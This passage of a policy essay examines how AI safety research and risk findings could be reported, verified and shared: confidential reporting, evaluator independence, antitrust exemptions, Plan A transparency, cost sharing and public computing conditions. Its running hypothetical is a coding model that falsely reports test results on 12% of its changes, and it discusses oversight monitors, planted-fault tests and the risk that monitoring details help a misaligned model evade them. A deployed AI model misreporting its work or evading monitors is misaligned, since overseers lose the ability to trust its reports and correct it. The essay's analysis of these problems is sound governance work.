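The question about human review would be especially useful in the coding case. Suppose the company's model makes 1,000 changes to the software that will train its successor and misreports the tests on 12% of them. If experts review 40% of the changes and catch every false report they see, 72 false reports go undetected (1,000 × 0.12 × 0.6). If the misreporting rate were 3%, the number would be 18. A regulator needs both the misreporting rate and the review rate to calculate this number. The paper asks for scores on misalignment tests, which could include the misreporting rate, but those scores are not among its four priorities.

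Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch specific violations. They argue that a description of the training does not generally expose particular weaknesses, while details of a monitoring system might help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. By that reasoning, publishing the training change would carry little security risk, and the company's main reason for withholding it would be commercial.

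They accept that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think companies have weak incentives to mislead because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic for a confidential report, because only the officials who receive it are likely to challenge a false claim. If the claim were public, a former employee or a rival might also contradict it.

Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, propose measurements that would be harder to fudge. They want a federal task force to set a standard under which companies could report confidentially to the government. One measurement is the share of planted faults that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. American airport security runs a similar test by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. In the coding case, the company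 could plant 100 false test reports among its model's ordinary work and report how many went undetected.

The human part of this system needs testing. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or 1 in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how long people take to act. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Apollo has tested monitoring systems at both companies and so stands to gain work from such a standard, though that doesn't make the measurements less useful.

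An earlier proposal focuses more on companies' incentives to cooperate. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), summarises a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, with a co-author from IAPS. Companies would report safety-critical information to government, other developers and civil society, with the amount of detail depending on the recipient. They could report damaging information anonymously. They might also pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. Under a mandatory version, regulators could penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, and the law would shield companies from some liability for what they disclosed.

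Anonymity would help less than it appears to, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report that one of them had found a 12% misreporting rate in a new coding assistant might be easy to trace from the date alone. If a company paid a $50 million deposit and got back $10 million a year, it would have a good reason to attend meetings and file reports, but no reason to include the 12% figure unless someone else could discover the omission.

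### Who checks the evaluators?

CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free model access and tokens from the companies, which it also uses for its research and engineering. Access is probably worth more than a fee to an organisation that can't do its main job without it, and a company can withdraw access from an evaluator it finds too critical. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are good evidence that this dependence hasn't biased it, but they are less reassuring about lesser-known evaluators that need approval to publish and hope for more access next time.

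A regulator that assigned evaluators, or gave them a legal right of entry, would remove much of this pressure. The regulator might still depend on the same few experts, since METR also works with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compared METR's team unfavourably with the resident examiners at large banks and called the arrangement a pilot. Krell's company sells security services, but the staffing figures support his claim. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. That is 5,000 for each METR employee on site. Evaluators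 can sample the agents' work, as auditors do, and would quickly find a fault that affects 12% of coding tasks, but they might never find one that affects 0.01%.

Every organisation that receives the training change is another place it can be stolen from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A small nonprofit that holds secrets from four of the world's most valuable AI developers will attract more capable attackers than these. Having evaluators work on a company's own premises and hardware reduces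 the risk of theft but makes them more dependent on the company.

Confidential reports exclude people who would never be approved to read them, and this drawback is the hardest to reduce. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. She thinks the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so a private verdict deserves less trust than it would in an established profession such as accounting.

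A dispute about METR's own work supports her argument. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's best-known chart, which tracks how long a task AI can complete, leads forecasters to overestimate what AI can do in practice. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their companies. He may be wrong, but anyone can examine the data and reply. Naam says he used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published comparable detail. Critics therefore cannot easily test METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed in the same way, though that finding may matter more.

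Cotra adds that competitors mainly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make private exchanges difficult. Researchers at one company read another's system cards and risk reports to see how it handles problems such as training and monitoring, but usually find too little detail to copy its methods. They would not learn of the training change if it appeared only in a confidential model report or an evaluator's notes.

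## Sharing safety advances with rival developers

Rival developers have the most direct use for a new safety technique. Proposals for getting it to them range from protection against antitrust lawsuits for companies that talk to each other to an international deal that would open almost all AI research to the public.

In the coding case, suppose five rivals sell assistants with the same fault. The company could send them its training change immediately, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the agreement is voluntary and doesn't require them to share a technique that customers would pay for. It also doesn't cover SpaceXAI or the smaller developers, which are not members, as Just Security's *Antitrust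 Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a court's treatment of a safety agreement would depend on the agreement's details.

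A researcher who emails the training change to a rival probably doesn't restrain trade, and customers get a second honest coding assistant. The antitrust risk grows if the two companies also discuss release dates. If they agree not to sell an assistant until its misreporting rate falls to 3%, they have arguably restricted output, which is a classic antitrust violation. A safety motive might not excuse the agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defence.

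In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thinks keeping this promise could amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output, since the other company would presumably have to consent to the help.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and a venture that loses can limit what it pays to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so the company and a rival could set up a joint project on misreporting and share what it produced. The act does not protect agreements that restrict output or require companies to share inventions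 made outside the venture, though such agreements are not necessarily illegal. The company invented its training change alone, so an agreement requiring it to share the change would not be protected. Just Security adds that the act's notification process suits formal contracts and is of little use to researchers who need to warn each other quickly.

Cybersecurity offers a closer precedent. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that companies were reluctant to tell competitors about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of this information. The statement described how federal enforcers would act, but it could not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. Congress went further in 2015 and exempted companies from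 the antitrust laws when they share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some AI research, but he would not want companies to rely on that argument.

In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000 and described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, was FTC chair by March 2026, and the agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement.

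### What the Banks-Schiff bill would exempt

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with two members of the House. It follows the 2015 cybersecurity law and would protect companies that share information or help each other to address six kinds of risk:

- theft or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including copying a model by training on its outputs;
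- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure;
- a substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee or disable AI;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these risks;
- weaknesses that let outsiders gain unauthorised access, if this creates one of these risks or one of the four countries directs it.

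The bill would also let companies coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model, which goes well beyond the 2015 law. For example, several companies might agree to give the government 90 days to test their new models before release. A company that did this alone could lose customers to competitors.

A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. It would need internal controls on how it used what it received, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse.

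The coding case fits these terms badly. Even if false test reports count as a threat to people's ability to oversee AI, the training change also makes the assistant more attractive to customers, and a rival would want to use it in a product immediately. Both companies might struggle to show that safety was their only purpose. They could more easily defend a narrower exchange, such as a warning that a common way of rewarding models teaches them to fake test results.

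The exemption does not seem to have survived in the must-pass annual defense bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The phrase "had secured" and the headline suggest that they had since lost it. Congress had not finished the bill by 17 November, when *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged it to pass a version that would not harm the AI chip industry. Negotiators could therefore still have restored the exemption, but on this evidence it is best regarded as a proposal.

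### Do companies need an exemption?

The most specific evidence of a chilling effect comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He testified that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify Chinese companies that copy their models, and had not discussed how to counter the copying at all. Just Security also reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not working together more. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, company lawyers would probably not allow much contact between ordinary researchers.

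This is decent evidence that lawyers slow companies down, but most of it comes from people who want an exemption. The Just Security article is by people who developed a similar legislative proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. Meserole's example also concerns a threat that every member wants to stop. It is weak evidence about whether a company would share a technique like the training change, which it has a commercial reason to keep to itself even if antitrust law allows sharing. The Just Security article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic did evaluate each other's models in 2025, but they tested only public models, and Felstead suggests this may have been because they feared regulators.

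The argument that no exemption is needed goes back to the agencies' view in 2014 that legitimate sharing was already legal. Just Security partly agrees. It presumes that companies may already share some information about AI risks, and says the 2015 law may have clarified the boundaries of antitrust law more than it changed them. If the only problem is uncertainty about the law, the agencies could help a lot by publishing new guidance, which RAND, the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott and others have requested. But guidance would leave companies exposed to private and state lawsuits, and it would probably not be enough to protect a coordinated delay.

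Critics of exemptions also fear, with good precedent, that companies will use safety as cover for a cartel. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers over an agreement to share patents on pollution-control equipment. It alleged that they had used the agreement to avoid competing to be the first to clean up exhaust fumes. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. Similarly, if six AI developers privately exchanged their misreporting rates, they might come to regard 3% as good enough, and none would then need to spend money on reaching 1%.

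The Banks-Schiff safeguards address this better for delays, which companies must report in advance, than for quiet agreements about how much safety is enough. Felstead suggests a narrower way to make pauses legal. He would amend the research act to allow temporary restrictions on output, subject to review, if they have a demonstrable link to a specific danger.

The company can share the training change more simply by publishing it without consulting its rivals. It would then have made no agreement with them, so the Sherman Act's ban on agreements in restraint of trade is unlikely to apply. Antitrust law therefore matters more for joint testing, private warnings and pauses than for publication, and an antitrust exemption would not give the company a new reason to publish.

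### Requiring developers to publish alignment methods

The LessWrong essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes requiring developers to publish their alignment methods (techniques for making AI systems behave as intended) while controlling the methods that make models more powerful. The essay focuses on governments, which it predicts will take over the race to build advanced AI, but it proposes applying the rule to every developer.

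Developers would have to publish their training code and procedures, tests that anyone could run, and the results of attempts to make their models misbehave. They would also have to disclose alignment failures and let a third party reproduce their work before deployment. An independent authority similar to the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology would decide what counts as an alignment improvement. International inspectors would check compliance, as they do for nuclear materials.

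In the coding case, the public and the company's rivals would get the 12% figure, the training change and the 1,000 tasks, far more than they would get under any of the state laws or federal bills.

The essay argues that a country would lose almost nothing by sharing safety advances. If the United States published a better way of detecting deception, its adversaries would be less likely to lose control of their AI systems, and the United States would keep its lead in building powerful ones. This may hold for a tool that detects deception. The argument is much less convincing for companies, because the essay also claims that alignment methods do not help anyone "build better products", and the training change obviously does.

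The essay accepts that some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, improve both safety and capability. Developers could remove the details that make models more capable, though this would make the work harder to reproduce. Where this was impossible, the public would have to accept a small boost to capabilities. But the training change makes the assistant more honest and more useful at once, so developers may be unable to remove those details without withholding the whole method. The authority would have to rule on many cases like this, and developers could label research as capabilities work to avoid publishing it.

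### Plan A and total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would avoid such rulings by having companies disclose almost everything. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, introduces Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan includes "total research transparency". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

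Plan A would divide data centres into two types. Inference data centres would run approved models for customers. Research data centres would do all the training and experiments, and would sort the resulting information into three databases:

- **Closed:** model weights, the models' internal activity, some training data and some training settings. Nobody could look at these directly, including the company's own researchers.
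- **Internal:** all other information, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People inside the secure site could read it.
- **Public:** a record of everything that enters or leaves the site, including researchers' work on the computers. Anyone could ask for material from the internal database, and whatever came out would be available to all.

Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the latest models, including versions still in training.

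In the coding case, a rival could request the company's code, transcripts and original test results from the internal database, instead of waiting for a system card or asking for the 12%. It could also run the 1,000 tasks on the model from before and after the training change, if the company had kept both versions. It is less certain that the rival could copy the change. A rewritten rule for rewarding the model would be in the code, but if the company had built a huge collection of training examples, some of that data might be in the closed database. The plan roughly estimates that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak out under total transparency. The rest would not, partly because large datasets are hard to pass on.

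To protect the weights, the plan would limit all outgoing data to about 1 megabyte a second and auction the capacity. Even at that speed, a thief could copy out a model with 1 trillion parameters, which takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, in 23 days. But the thief would need nearly all the capacity and would have to disguise the weights as something else, because every transfer would also go into the public database. The plan treats the limit as one of several layers of defence.

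Verification depends on finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan, explains that the two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through manufacturers' sales records, and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. Anyone running a secret project on the remaining 1.5% could still read the published algorithms. This is the plan's main security risk, and one reason it also includes efforts to slow the discovery of new algorithms.

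So much openness would greatly help the people who enforce safety rules. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* points out that outsiders could see whether a company was following a rule, so nobody would have to define every edge case in advance. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good at this, because they have the expertise and gain from exposing a rival. Plan A adds that competitors share some biases, since all of them may oppose industry-wide rules. It therefore proposes that academics and the public see the evidence too.

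According to the plan, transparency would also weaken the race between companies. Suppose a new design would make models more capable but their reasoning impossible to read. Today each company has a reason to investigate it in case a competitor develops it first. If every company could see the others' experiments, none would gain much from starting work on it, because the others would copy any success immediately.

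Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects that compulsory disclosure will damage the incentive to invent new algorithms. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that this is "a feature, not a bug", because it favors fewer new algorithms. It also concedes that the plan's policies would cut AI companies' profits dramatically in the short run.

That reply works for capabilities but not for safety, because Plan A would also give companies less reason to look for something like the training change. Plan A predicts a large increase in the number of outside researchers who can work on the latest models. Their work might more than make up for what companies stop doing, but it might not if good safety work needs the large engineering teams that only companies can afford. Plan A acknowledges that companies may also avoid tests that could embarrass them. Outsiders could run the 1,000 coding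 tasks themselves if they thought of doing so.

Planned Obsolescence calls total transparency "a very tall order", since it would wipe out some of the most valuable intellectual property in the world and much of the United States' lead over China. Plan A's fallback options include "filtered transparency", in which researchers and auditors would work inside a secure site and release redacted reports. The estimated leakage of algorithms would then fall to 47%. A co-author says in a comment on the reply to Krier that the rest of Plan A does not depend on total transparency. With filtered transparency, the public would probably get the misreporting rates and perhaps a description of the training change, much as it might from an embedded evaluator today.

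### Free-riding and who should pay

Krier's objection is a version of the free-rider problem, in which each company waits for another to do the research. Suppose the training change costs $6 million to develop. It is worth $9 million to its developer if nobody else has it, because it wins customers, but only $4 million if everyone does. Each of the five rivals would gain $3 million from using it.

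| Arrangement | Gain to the company | Gain to each rival | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the method secret | $3 million | Nothing | $3 million |
| The company must share it free | −$2 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| The company must share it and all six split the cost | $3 million | $2 million | $13 million |

Free sharing matches paid sharing in the last column only if a company does the research. A company that expects to lose $2 million will not start, so the total will be zero. If the six companies split the cost, each pays $1 million. The company that does the research ends up as well off as it would have been if it had kept the results secret, and slightly better off than the rivals that waited.

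The European Union already requires competitors to share some safety research and split its cost. Its chemicals regulation, REACH (2006), requires companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it and submit data on its hazards. If an earlier registrant has submitted a study on vertebrate animals, a newcomer must ask to use that study rather than repeat it. The two companies must make every effort to agree on a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way to share the cost. If they fail, the European Chemicals Agency can let the newcomer rely on the study, and the earlier registrant can claim the newcomer's share of the cost in a national court. Other registrants may use a study's summary for free 12 years after it was submitted. American pesticide law also makes later applicants pay for some of the data they rely on.

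REACH shows that a regulator can force rivals to share research without making it free. But costs are easier to establish for a chemical study, which has an invoice, than for a safety research result, whose cost includes the attempts that failed. Suppose the company spent its $6 million on three attempts at $2 million each, and only the third worked. If the rivals reimburse only their share of the successful attempt, they pay about $330,000 each, or $1.67 million together. The company loses about $330,000 ($4 million − $6 million + $1.67 million), so it would again have been better off waiting. A fair scheme would have to cover a reasonable amount of failed work, and companies would be tempted to overstate their costs.

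REACH also makes it easy to see who uses a study, because a company can't legally sell the chemical without registering it. But a rival AI developer could adopt the published training change without telling anyone. Regulators could instead charge every large developer a flat fee, though a company whose models never had the fault would reasonably object to paying for the fix.

A more basic difference is that a chemical's hazards are much the same whoever makes it, so one company's study is valid for the others. The 12% rate applies to a single model, so a rival could not use it to work out how often its own assistant misreports. REACH also doesn't make companies reveal how they manufacture a chemical, so the closest equivalent for AI would leave the training change secret.

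The 1,000 coding tasks and the scoring code are the best match for cost sharing. If regulators required every developer to measure misreporting before selling a coding assistant, the first company could supply the test and the others could pay towards it, with each publishing its own rate. An accountant could check what the tasks cost, and the regulator would know who had used them. Companies might train their models to do well on a test they had all seen, so the regulator would need to hold some tasks back.

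## Publication conditions on public research money and public computing

Governments support a large share of academic research through grants and free time on public computers, and they can make publication a condition of both. Medicine has the most useful record of how such conditions work, because the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, spent three years asking researchers to make their papers public before Congress told it to require this.

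### From a request to a requirement

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research that leads to about 80,000 papers a year. NIH (2005) announced that from that May it would ask researchers to send the final manuscript of each accepted paper to PubMed Central, a free online archive. The archive would release the paper within 12 months of publication. Two-thirds of the public comments had favoured a six-month limit, but NIH chose 12 months out of deference to some publishers.

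Compliance with NIH's request for manuscripts was below 4% by early 2006, according to NNLM's *Update on the NIH Public Access Policy* (2006), a notice from a network of medical libraries, and handling the manuscripts it received was costing NIH $1 million a year. An advisory group had already recommended turning the request into a requirement. Congress did so in a December 2007 spending law, for papers accepted from 7 April 2008. NIH (2009) reported a large jump in compliance within months, and Poynder (2012) published later figures.

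| Period | Rule | Share of eligible papers deposited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | Request | Below 4% | NNLM |
| May 2005 to December 2007 | Request | 19% | NIH |
| April to August 2008 | Requirement | About 56% a month | NIH |
| End of 2008 | Requirement | 49% | Poynder |
| End of 2009 | Requirement | 70% | Poynder |
| 2012 | Requirement | 75% | Poynder |

The figures are not fully consistent. The 19% counts papers from all sources, which may explain why it is so much higher than the 4%, and the 56% was an early estimate. But the overall change is too large to be explained by differences in counting. At 80,000 papers a year, it amounts to a rise from about 15,000 free papers to 60,000.

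The requirement may not be the only reason more papers were deposited. NIH also ran awareness campaigns, got better at tracking papers, and made it easier for publishers to deposit manuscripts on authors' behalf. However, it had tried much of this while the policy was voluntary. Its staff had met with publishers, universities and patient groups dozens of times, exchanged hundreds of letters with them, and built an online submission system, but four out of five papers were still not deposited.

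More surprisingly, compliance reached 75% with little threat of a penalty. NIH had enforced the rule only loosely, if at all, before it announced a tougher approach in November 2012, The Scientist reported. For grant years starting from July 2013, it would delay the next award until all the papers from that grant complied, according to a guide from Mass General, a Boston hospital. This sanction is effective because NIH pays grants one year at a time, after a progress report. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the academic AI research in the United States, does not work this way, according to NC State University. NSF would need another penalty, such as turning down later applications.

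University researchers mostly follow a clear rule even when nobody checks, perhaps because publishing is how they get promoted. A company that makes money from secrecy has much more reason to look for exceptions, so the 75% is probably higher than a similar rule would achieve with AI developers.

The 12-month delay lasted much longer than the voluntary policy. In August 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked federal agencies that fund research to drop such delays by the end of 2025, and to have researchers share the data behind their papers. NIH planned to comply on the last day of 2025, then brought the date forward to 1 July, according to UC Santa Cruz's *NIH accelerates effective date for the 2024 NIH Public Access Policy* (2025). University of Idaho Library's *NIH Public Access Requirements* explains that NIH-funded papers must now be free to read on the day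 they are published, even if the grant is older than the policy. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has required immediate free access to articles submitted since April 2022. It also requires authors to state where readers can find the underlying data, or that the data are not available.

### What an open-access rule leaves out

Under all these rules, a researcher who never submits a paper, or whose paper no journal accepts, has nothing to deposit. Anneliese Taylor of the UC San Francisco library notes that the NIH policy applies only to peer-reviewed articles, while a separate policy from 2023 covers data. The data policy expects researchers to share, by the end of the grant, the data needed to confirm their findings, even if they publish nothing. Neither policy generally requires them to release their code.

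Suppose a university group, not a company, did the work in the coding case, using an openly available model and a grant with NIH's terms. If the group writes a paper, everyone can read the 12% and 3% figures on publication day, along with whatever the paper explains about the training change. The deposit must include the article's supplementary material, so if the 1,000 tasks are in an appendix, the public gets those too. The transcripts might count as data, but the group could leave the scoring code unpublished.

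If the group loses interest after finding the 12%, or its training change fails, the open-access rule does not require it to publish anything. American law addresses this problem separately for clinical trials by requiring sponsors to report many results whether or not they publish them.

Open-access rules would also change less in AI than they did in medicine. NIH was trying to get papers out from behind journals' paywalls, but AI researchers usually post their papers online for free already. An open-access rule would not make a developer publish safety research it has withheld.

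None of these conditions apply to a frontier developer that takes no grants, but they would if it worked with a publicly funded university, because NIH's rule covers any paper that results even partly from its direct funding. If the company in the coding case wrote up its training change with a professor whose NIH grant paid for a tenth of the project, the whole paper would have to be free to read. Before the project began, the company's lawyers would presumably settle what the paper could include.

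### Free computing in return for open results

Publication conditions are more promising when attached to computing time, since AI researchers need a lot of it and universities have little. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free computing, data and access to models. According to NSF, which leads the programme, it began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private partners.

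In its first call for projects, the NAIRR Pilot gave priority to work on safe and trustworthy AI, including ways to test systems and ensure they obey safety guarantees. Applicants had to accept that "all project results must be open and publishable". This condition is broader than NIH's rule, which covers only accepted papers. In the coding case, the NAIRR condition would cover the 12% even if the training change had failed.

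But "publishable" work may still go unpublished, because the call sets no penalty for a team that doesn't publish or otherwise share its results, as teams are expected to do. Projects were meant to finish within six months, so NAIRR would have no next instalment to withhold, though it could refuse a later request. It does get a three-page final report, and it posts the title and abstract of every project it supports, so outsiders would know that a team had set out to measure misreporting, and could ask what happened.

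The terms have since become a little more demanding. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* tells applicants to make "all project products publicly available, to the extent possible", and projects can now last 12 months. On an ordinary reading, the products of the coding project would include the tasks, the scoring code and the retrained model. A university group that followed these terms would publish its findings, method and artefacts, which is more than any of the state laws or federal bills would get a company to publish. However, AI safety no longer has special priority and is now one of several listed subjects, which include agriculture and cancer treatment.

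Companies may also be able to use NAIRR, according to 2026 slides from the NAIRR Pilot. Applicants to the first call who expected to produce commercial intellectual property were told to make arrangements directly with the organisation supplying the computing. The call does not explain how this fits with the rule that all results must be open. A start-up that had invented the training change might agree to publish the 12% and 3% figures and ask the supplier for terms that let it keep the method.

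NAIRR also lacks a permanent basis in law. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it. Such a law would be a natural place for Congress to turn the expectation of publishing into a requirement, as it did for NIH.

### CalCompute and the European programmes

California could still write stronger terms for CalCompute, its planned public computing cluster. The vetoed SB 1047 would have focused the cluster primarily on research into the "safe and secure deployment" of large AI models and on support for equitable innovation, according to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). SB 53 revived the cluster in 2025 with the vaguer purpose of advancing AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Its section on CalCompute does not require users to publish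 anything.

The CalCompute section of the law, as the California Legislature passed it, mostly sets up a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably housed within the University of California. Its members would come from universities, labour unions, advocacy groups and the technology field. By 1 January 2027, the state must send the Legislature the consortium's report on costs, governance and which users and projects to support. The law would allow the consortium to recommend that all CalCompute users be required to publish their safety results, including disappointing ones, or that companies be allowed to keep theirs private.

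The consortium cannot recommend anything until the legislature appropriates funds for the section, which takes effect only then. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, was still asking for that money and saying that the consortium could not form without it. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in its register of official reports, listed no report as filed. CalCompute therefore has no terms of use to examine, and SB 53's promise of public computing has so far had no effect on what anyone publishes.

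In November 2026, CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* reported that about 20 community college districts and university campuses already shared AI computing over California's academic fibre network. The community colleges want $21 million from the state next year to extend this. Their main reasons are cost, control over student data and tracking energy and water use, so a duty to publish safety research would be an addition to the plan.

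Europe's AI Factories, built around public supercomputers run by the EuroHPC partnership, offer free computing time to start-ups and small companies, partly to help them develop products. A duty to publish everything would put off the firms the programme is meant to help, but a narrower duty might not. A start-up that had to disclose how often its coding assistant misreported test results could still keep its training methods secret and sell the assistant, though it might resent having to publish a figure that its larger competitors could withhold.

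### How much publication can public computing buy?

Suppose the government went further and offered a frontier developer computing time in exchange for its safety research. In the earlier example, the training change was worth $9 million to the company as a secret and $4 million if every competitor had it. The company would therefore want at least $5 million of computing time to publish it. If an hour on one advanced AI chip costs $2.50, that is 2 million chip-hours.

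Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of the UK's AI Research Resource, opened in 2025 as the country's most powerful supercomputer. Its 5,448 advanced chips provide about 131,000 chip-hours a day. Compensating the company with computing time would take the entire machine for 15 days, during which no British scientist could use it, and the public would get one technique in return. The price and the value of the secret are assumptions, but they would have to be far off for this to look like a good bargain.

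The company may not want public computing time. xAI had about 200,000 chips in its Colossus cluster by mid-2025, roughly 37 times as many as the public supercomputer Isambard-AI, and the largest private clusters have grown since. A developer of that size would gain little from waiting for time on a public machine, especially one whose operators could inspect its work.

American budgets are small by the same standard. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) received $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to run NAIRR's new operations centre. A company that barely qualified as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act would spend $1 billion on AI development in three years, or about $333 million a year. The $35 million pays for coordinating NAIRR and not for the computers, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But NSF's offer of $100 million to as many as ten regional computing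 hubs is also mainly for coordination, training and staff, and the hubs are supposed to find much of the hardware money elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that pooling regional resources would provide computing on a scale that no federal programme could reach alone.

Much of the help comes from the companies that a publication condition would have to bind. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that in October 2026, 11 technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium supporting the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science. OpenAI pledged $200 million. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* in The Vanguard USA, a minor outlet that cites a White House fact sheet.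 The fact sheet doesn't give the valuation method or the delivery period, so the true cost to the companies could be much lower. Even so, the three developers promised five times what NSF is spending on its hubs. An agency that depends on OpenAI for computing is in a weak position to offer it computing in exchange for its safety research.

CalCompute could end up in the same position. The law lets the University of California accept private donations for it and requires the consortium to describe any proposed partnerships with technology companies. If a developer paid for part of the cluster, it would be very awkward for the cluster to set strict terms for that developer.

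Federal research grants might reach companies more effectively. FedScoop reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits among the participants in the first 278 team awards from a $293 million Genesis Mission competition. The Department of Energy could require every team to publish what it learned about its AI systems' reliability, including failures. A team that used the coding model to write scientific software would then publish the 12% figure as part of the project. But the competition required large teams to have a private partner, so a company that disliked the condition could withdraw and make its team ineligible unless another partner joined.

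A company could also get around a condition that applied only to one project. The company in the coding case could use its own chips to study misreporting, keep the results private, and use a public machine for something harmless. To reach the 12%, the condition would have to cover all of the company's safety research, wherever it did the work. A developer with plenty of chips would refuse such terms. Academics would accept them easily, as would some nonprofits and start-ups that have more to gain from free computing than from secrecy, but these are the groups that least need a publication requirement, and most academics publish anyway.

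### Paying outsiders to do the research

Public computing would be better used to let people outside the companies do their own safety research. If each of the 1,000 coding tasks occupied one chip for ten minutes, running them all would take 167 chip-hours and cost about $420. Testing a change in training, using 100 chips for a week, would take 16,800 chip-hours and cost $42,000. A government might have to spend $5 million to buy one company's method, and the same money would cover the computing for 119 attempts of this size to find another. Most attempts would probably fail, and the researchers' pay would be an additional cost, but under NAIRR's terms the failures would be open as well.

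The researchers would need a model they could retrain. Universities already have several, because they build their own AI services on open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma, Kimi and DeepSeek, which anyone can download and change. Chris Lupo of Cal Poly San Luis Obispo told CalMatters that such systems let staff and students run experiments without worrying that a supplier will change the model halfway through. If a university measures a figure like the 12% on a commercial assistant and the company updates the assistant the following week, nobody can repeat the measurement.

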